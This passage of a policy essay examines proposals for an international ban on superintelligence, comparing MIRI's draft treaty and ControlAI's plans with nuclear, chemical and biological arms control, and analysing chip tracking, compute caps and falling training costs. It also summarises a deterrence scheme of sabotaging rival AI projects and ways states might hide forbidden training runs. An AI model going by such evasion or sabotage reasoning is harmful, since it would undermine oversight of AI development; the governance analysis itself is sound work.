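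Lewis also wants as few countries as possible in the negotiations, because each additional one makes agreement harder. That is a problem for ControlAI, because its ban eventually has to cover everyone capable of building superintelligence. The US and China could start with a bilateral deal, as the US and the Soviet Union did with SALT, but Lewis expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to take part.

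In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with ControlAI that losing control of a superintelligence could be fatal to humanity, but draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

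Hendrycks and his co-authors propose deterrence instead, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country tried to gain dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country knows this, none tries. The rivals could begin with espionage, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a government could protect its project by putting a large data centre underground, because construction would be three to five times slower and the cost would rise into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

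This approach has the advantage of not requiring any state to sign a treaty. But it requires each government to judge correctly, from the outside, when a rival's project has become dangerous, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. It also overlaps with treaty proposals, since Scher includes the destruction of AI infrastructure among MIRI's last-resort options and showed the three authors' escalation ladder in his talk. Miotti's 2026 essay proposes no use of force, so it does not answer the three authors' objection that states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

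ControlAI's main reply to all these sceptics is that no country has an interest in an AI that nobody can control. There is some sign that governments are worried. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, reported in *Statement* (2026) that world leaders had called at the UN in September 2026 for restraint in the race to build it. He welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation needed practical solutions. ControlAI wants conditional agreements, under which no country has to stop alone. These would help a government that fears losing the race more than it wants to win it.

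However, a government can fear losing control of an AI and still take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials who see defeat by a rival as the worst outcome would tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control of an AI, which is at least 33,000 times Compton's limit.

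### What happened when states cheated

Agreements that suit governments when they sign can stop suiting them later. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, looked at what happened after inspectors or other governments found a violation. Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. After Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, the IAEA inspected, found violations and reported them to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to a deal, in effect from 2016, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted much closer inspection. In 2018 the US withdrew and brought back its own sanctions. Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026.

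Enforcement was also weak in Wasil's chemical weapons cases. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention found that Syria had broken it and suspended some of the country's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council. Baruch had tried to prevent this kind of protection in 1946 by proposing to remove the veto. In 2024 the US determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the organisation had not opened an official investigation when Wasil was writing that November.

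Iran and Syria were caught cheating, but the Soviet Union hid its violations of the Biological Weapons Convention for years. It had helped to create the treaty. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union built a vast secret weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

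The Soviet programme also counts against the expectation that governments will avoid weapons they can't control. Lewis thinks states rarely use biological weapons because the disease is as likely to infect the attacker as the target, but the Soviet Union still made them. However, a government can keep anthrax in a freezer, and ControlAI does not think it could store a superintelligence as safely.

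*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their type of oversight. The agreements come from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, where the team analysed them during a two-day research sprint in April 2026. In the strictest group, an independent body checks compliance. In others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight mechanism.

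The study did not measure how often states broke the agreements, so this figure is not a failure rate. Some agreements last without supervision. In 1817 the US and Britain agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, with no inspectorate, and the agreement is still in force because neither side has wanted a naval race there.

The trend over time is more worrying for ControlAI. Wan and his co-authors count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 without a successor. The researchers conclude that strong inspection regimes need some trust between rivals at a time when both feel vulnerable. Boudreaux and colleagues say something similar about the NPT.

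Wan and his co-authors find hope in the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. A group of willing states bypassed the slow UN talks, set a deadline and allowed majority voting. 111 countries signed, but the US, Russia and China did not. Such a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon, but a ban on superintelligence without the US and China would leave out the two countries most likely to build it.

Wasil is more hopeful than these cases might suggest. Inspectors gave governments information they could not otherwise have trusted, and sanctions brought Iran into negotiations. He does not expect any AI agreement to last forever, but thinks it should give researchers time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn how to build advanced AI safely. His argument fits ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, which asks for 20 years, but gives less support to the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want.

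### Banning something that does not exist

Governments usually limit weapons after seeing what they do, but nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. Governments outlawed chemical warfare in 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War, and every nuclear treaty came after the destruction of Hiroshima. Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear rules rest on a unique consensus that this destruction created.

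Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilárd, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret. In a 2015 case study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), also in Hatz's review, find that governments seriously considered radical proposals only between about 1944 and 1951, when the bomb had created a sense of crisis.

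Still, Kaplan goes too far when he says you can't ban something that doesn't exist. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had widely adopted them. Dozens of countries have outlawed human reproductive cloning, though nobody is known to have cloned a person.

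These bans had advantages that ControlAI's would lack, and none of them shows states giving up, in advance, something they badly wanted. The space treaty and the laser protocol restrict what states may do with a weapon but do not stop them from developing it. Missiles on land and in submarines also made nuclear weapons in orbit largely unnecessary. Cloning is the closest match because the law forbids creating a cloned baby at all, but a cloned baby gives no government power over its rivals.

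Acting early does remove one obstacle, however. The Baruch Plan failed partly because one side already had the bomb and the other did not, whereas no government is known to have a superintelligence to give up. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), the organisers of a new initiative make a related case for early action, calling on governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before present choices limit future ones.

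Miotti hopes that smaller shocks can have the effect that Hiroshima did. He points to Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The head of the US National Security Agency said it had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Kaplan calls the episode a "farcical kerfuffle". He suspects that many of the thousands of software flaws Mythos reportedly found were the same few bugs counted repeatedly, and thinks the model could have fixed them about as fast as it found them. Hiroshima left no room for this kind of dispute. A warning that people can dispute this much may not produce a treaty, and by the time the danger is indisputable, it may be too late for one.

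Scher offers several more precedents for restraint in research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on safety rules for new genetic engineering techniques. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but it did not ban the experiments. American law also treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether the constitution allows this.

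Scher warns, however, that no such precedent means a treaty would be normal or that governments already know how to do it. He describes even a ban on AI research, which he supports, as "only a little crazy".

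## Whether a ban could be checked as nuclear treaties are

A government that wanted a superintelligence ban would need a way to check whether its rivals were complying. ControlAI expects inspectors to track AI chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. The comparison works fairly well for today's chips, but it weakens as training methods improve.

### Chips and fissile material

The material for nuclear bombs and advanced AI chips are both very hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope needed for bombs, and a state typically has to raise that to about 90%, which takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Making advanced AI chips requires a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars and uses ASML's lithography machines.

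AI chip production is more concentrated than uranium enrichment, which more than a dozen countries have carried out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, reports that most AI chips come from one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies also dominate production of the special memory these chips need. But China is building its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its estimated capacity is only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

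The quantities of chips would make inspection harder. Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so one supplier shipped enough in three months to fill 125,000 clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That uncertainty would make it hard to draw up the opening inventory that IAEA-style accounting depends on.

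Larger data centres are easier to detect. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines are visible in satellite images. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

States can also hide enrichment plants, as Iran did inside a mountain at Fordow. But enriched uranium leaves particles that an inspector can pick up with a cloth, and chips leave no such residue. A chip can run a chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next. An IAEA inspector mainly has to know where the plutonium is and how much there is, whereas a chip inspector also has to know what the chips are doing.

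A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so it can be copied, unlike plutonium or a chip. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them.

Algorithms, the methods for training a model, are even harder to control because researchers can carry them in their heads. Bomb designs can be memorized too, but a state with a perfect design still can't build a bomb without plutonium, whereas a better training algorithm reduces the number of chips a state needs.

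In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic made its own comparison with arms control in *When AI builds itself*. It argued that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs, as 龙玥 reported in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. It added that the temptation to cheat is very strong, because whoever continues while others pause may take the lead.

### How a chip-based regime would work

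Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would lead a coalition with a technical body that does roughly the IAEA's job.

1. Each member declares its chips. Within 120 days it registers every cluster above the 16-H100 limit, with its location, chip types and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.
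2. Members keep these clusters at declared sites that inspectors can reach quickly. Small clusters may have to move to a larger data centre, but the owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
4. At the declared sites, inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the operator described it truthfully.
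5. Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing one further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who can examine the code and data. Smaller runs need no permission.
6. Members restrict research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored sites. Inspectors interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

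The technical body could exempt safe applications such as medical technology. The 10^24 limit is the same figure as in Miotti's 2023 proposal.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also worked out how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10^24 limit, and how soon governments should register them.

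| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | Value of satellites in finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

For clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips, the targets are close to the time a forbidden run would take. The timetable therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's text, which allows only 120 days to register everything, including the 16-chip clusters.

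The draft also has a political weakness, because either the US or China could block an inspection on its own territory. A member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus, and the council's first two members are the US and China. This is Baruch's veto problem again, and the Chemical Weapons Convention handles it better by requiring a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

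### What inspectors could do today

Some of the tools for checking a ban already exist. In an earlier MIRI review, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if states let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also likely to work and have strong precedents.

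Limiting the connections between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing technology. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a slow enough connection can prevent a large training run while leaving a chatbot usable.

Other tools will take longer to develop. One is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for good monitoring mechanisms built into the chips. Rerunning a rival's declared work requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but physical access can often substitute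 for missing technology.

Their review also describes a counterpart to the IAEA's material balance, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 694,000 chip-hours. The site has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a single violation. That is demanding but not obviously impossible, and a little harder than noticing 8 kg missing from a plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year. However, the number of chip-hours needed for a forbidden run keeps falling, unlike the amount of plutonium that matters, which stays at about 8 kg.

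### Why a compute cap loses force

Consider a cluster of 16 chips of the same kind, about the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, its speed is

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second

and the time it needs to reach the cap is

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

The two-year figure in MIRI's table comes from assuming faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Either way, few people would bother to cheat like this.

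But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years the cluster could match the original 10^24 FLOP model in about 50 days, with one thirty-sixth of the compute. After a little over two and a half years, matching it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, an amount MIRI's draft lets anyone use without reporting.

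The sixfold figure comes from a simple model. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes trained by the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

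They had suitable data for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold saving a year. After two years with no saving, the 16 chips would still need five years. They would need about 200 days at threefold a year, the older estimate that MIRI uses, and only 17 hours at fiftyfold. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for an even higher rate, but a commenter objects that a few unusually inefficient models account for most of the result.

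The example also assumes that methods developed for large training runs work equally well on small ones, which Ho and colleagues could not test in detail. The owner of the chips has to know the new methods, and the chips need enough memory to use them. The "same capability" is that of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start, which was well short of superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

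A treaty that capped compute might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending partly on investment in compute. If they are right, the cap would lose force more slowly than the past trend in algorithmic progress suggests.

There has been no comparable drop in the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg in 1945, and the US Department of Energy has since said that 4 kg is enough. Nuclear inspectors have had a milder version of the problem with uranium enrichment, because centrifuge plants use far less electricity than the plants they replaced and are easier to hide. But better centrifuges don't reduce the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors still have reason to look for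 a missing 25 kg.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that better algorithms would weaken their scheme. If efficiency triples every year, the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. The team does not know whether anyone could monitor those, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

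This is why their treaty restricts research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of the most important people. But they concede that a project using a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The treaty would then depend on the rules that are hardest to check.

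### The closing window

Recent evidence from Anthropic makes the problem look more urgent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

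MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26 FLOP, so these figures do not show that the limit would already have failed, but they do show that it left little margin. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell sixfold in a year, a developer could then match DeepSeek-V3 with half the compute that MIRI's draft allows.

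Progress may also be speeding up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. The same process could shorten the time a compute cap stays effective.

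Miotti concedes that monitoring may become impossible within years and takes this as a reason to sign a treaty quickly. Horowitz and Kahn see the falling need for chips as a reason not to rely on the nuclear model. Both could be right, since inspectors might be able to check a ban in 2027 but not in 2032. Signing early doesn't solve this unless the treaty also slows algorithmic progress, because otherwise monitoring gets harder even in the countries that signed. Miotti's 2026 essay doesn't set out research controls like MIRI's, so it leaves this part of the problem open.

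Regulators could measure something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms for that stage would lower the loss even if compute stayed the same. But Kaplan points out that this measure misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure its loss, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

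### Ending an agreement, and testing one

If monitoring is likely to get harder, the length of a treaty matters. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how existing arms control and environmental treaties end. None of them sets out conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and its restrictions could stop. Their provisions for ending mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

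Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the compute limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The agreement MIRI drafted would instead last indefinitely, until the dangers had been dealt with.

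The paper also warns that a compute limit alone does not pause AI, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. If efficiency tripled annually, after five years a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would match one that needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

A state could leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up. But a member that left with 10,000 H100s could break the limit in little more than a day. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for that condition, and a government determined to leave might ignore it.

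Governments could test much of this before signing a ban. MIRI's staged plan has the US and China try out methods of checking chip use before the full agreement. A useful trial would be blind, with the host mixing some training runs into a data centre's normal work and foreign inspectors trying to find them without knowing how many there were. If the inspectors missed runs that used 1% of the chip-hours, they could not enforce a 10^24 limit at a large site even with today's algorithms. A separate audit could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips inspectors find in one country. It would show how many chips are missing, but not how they are being used.

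On a smaller scale, Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems, so that they can check safety practices and monitor measures such as how it allocates compute. METR's assessment has already shown one difficulty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Inspectors from a rival government would have the same problem, with much less trust on either side.

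Researchers could test how long a cap would last by training a new model every year with the same 10^22 FLOP and the best available methods, then measuring how much better it was than the previous year's. MIRI's draft already provides for tests of models trained within its limits. If a research ban were in force and the yearly gains nearly stopped, Miotti's case for acting early would be much stronger. If efficiency still improved three- or sixfold a year, then however good the inspectors were, the critics would be right that the cap could not last.
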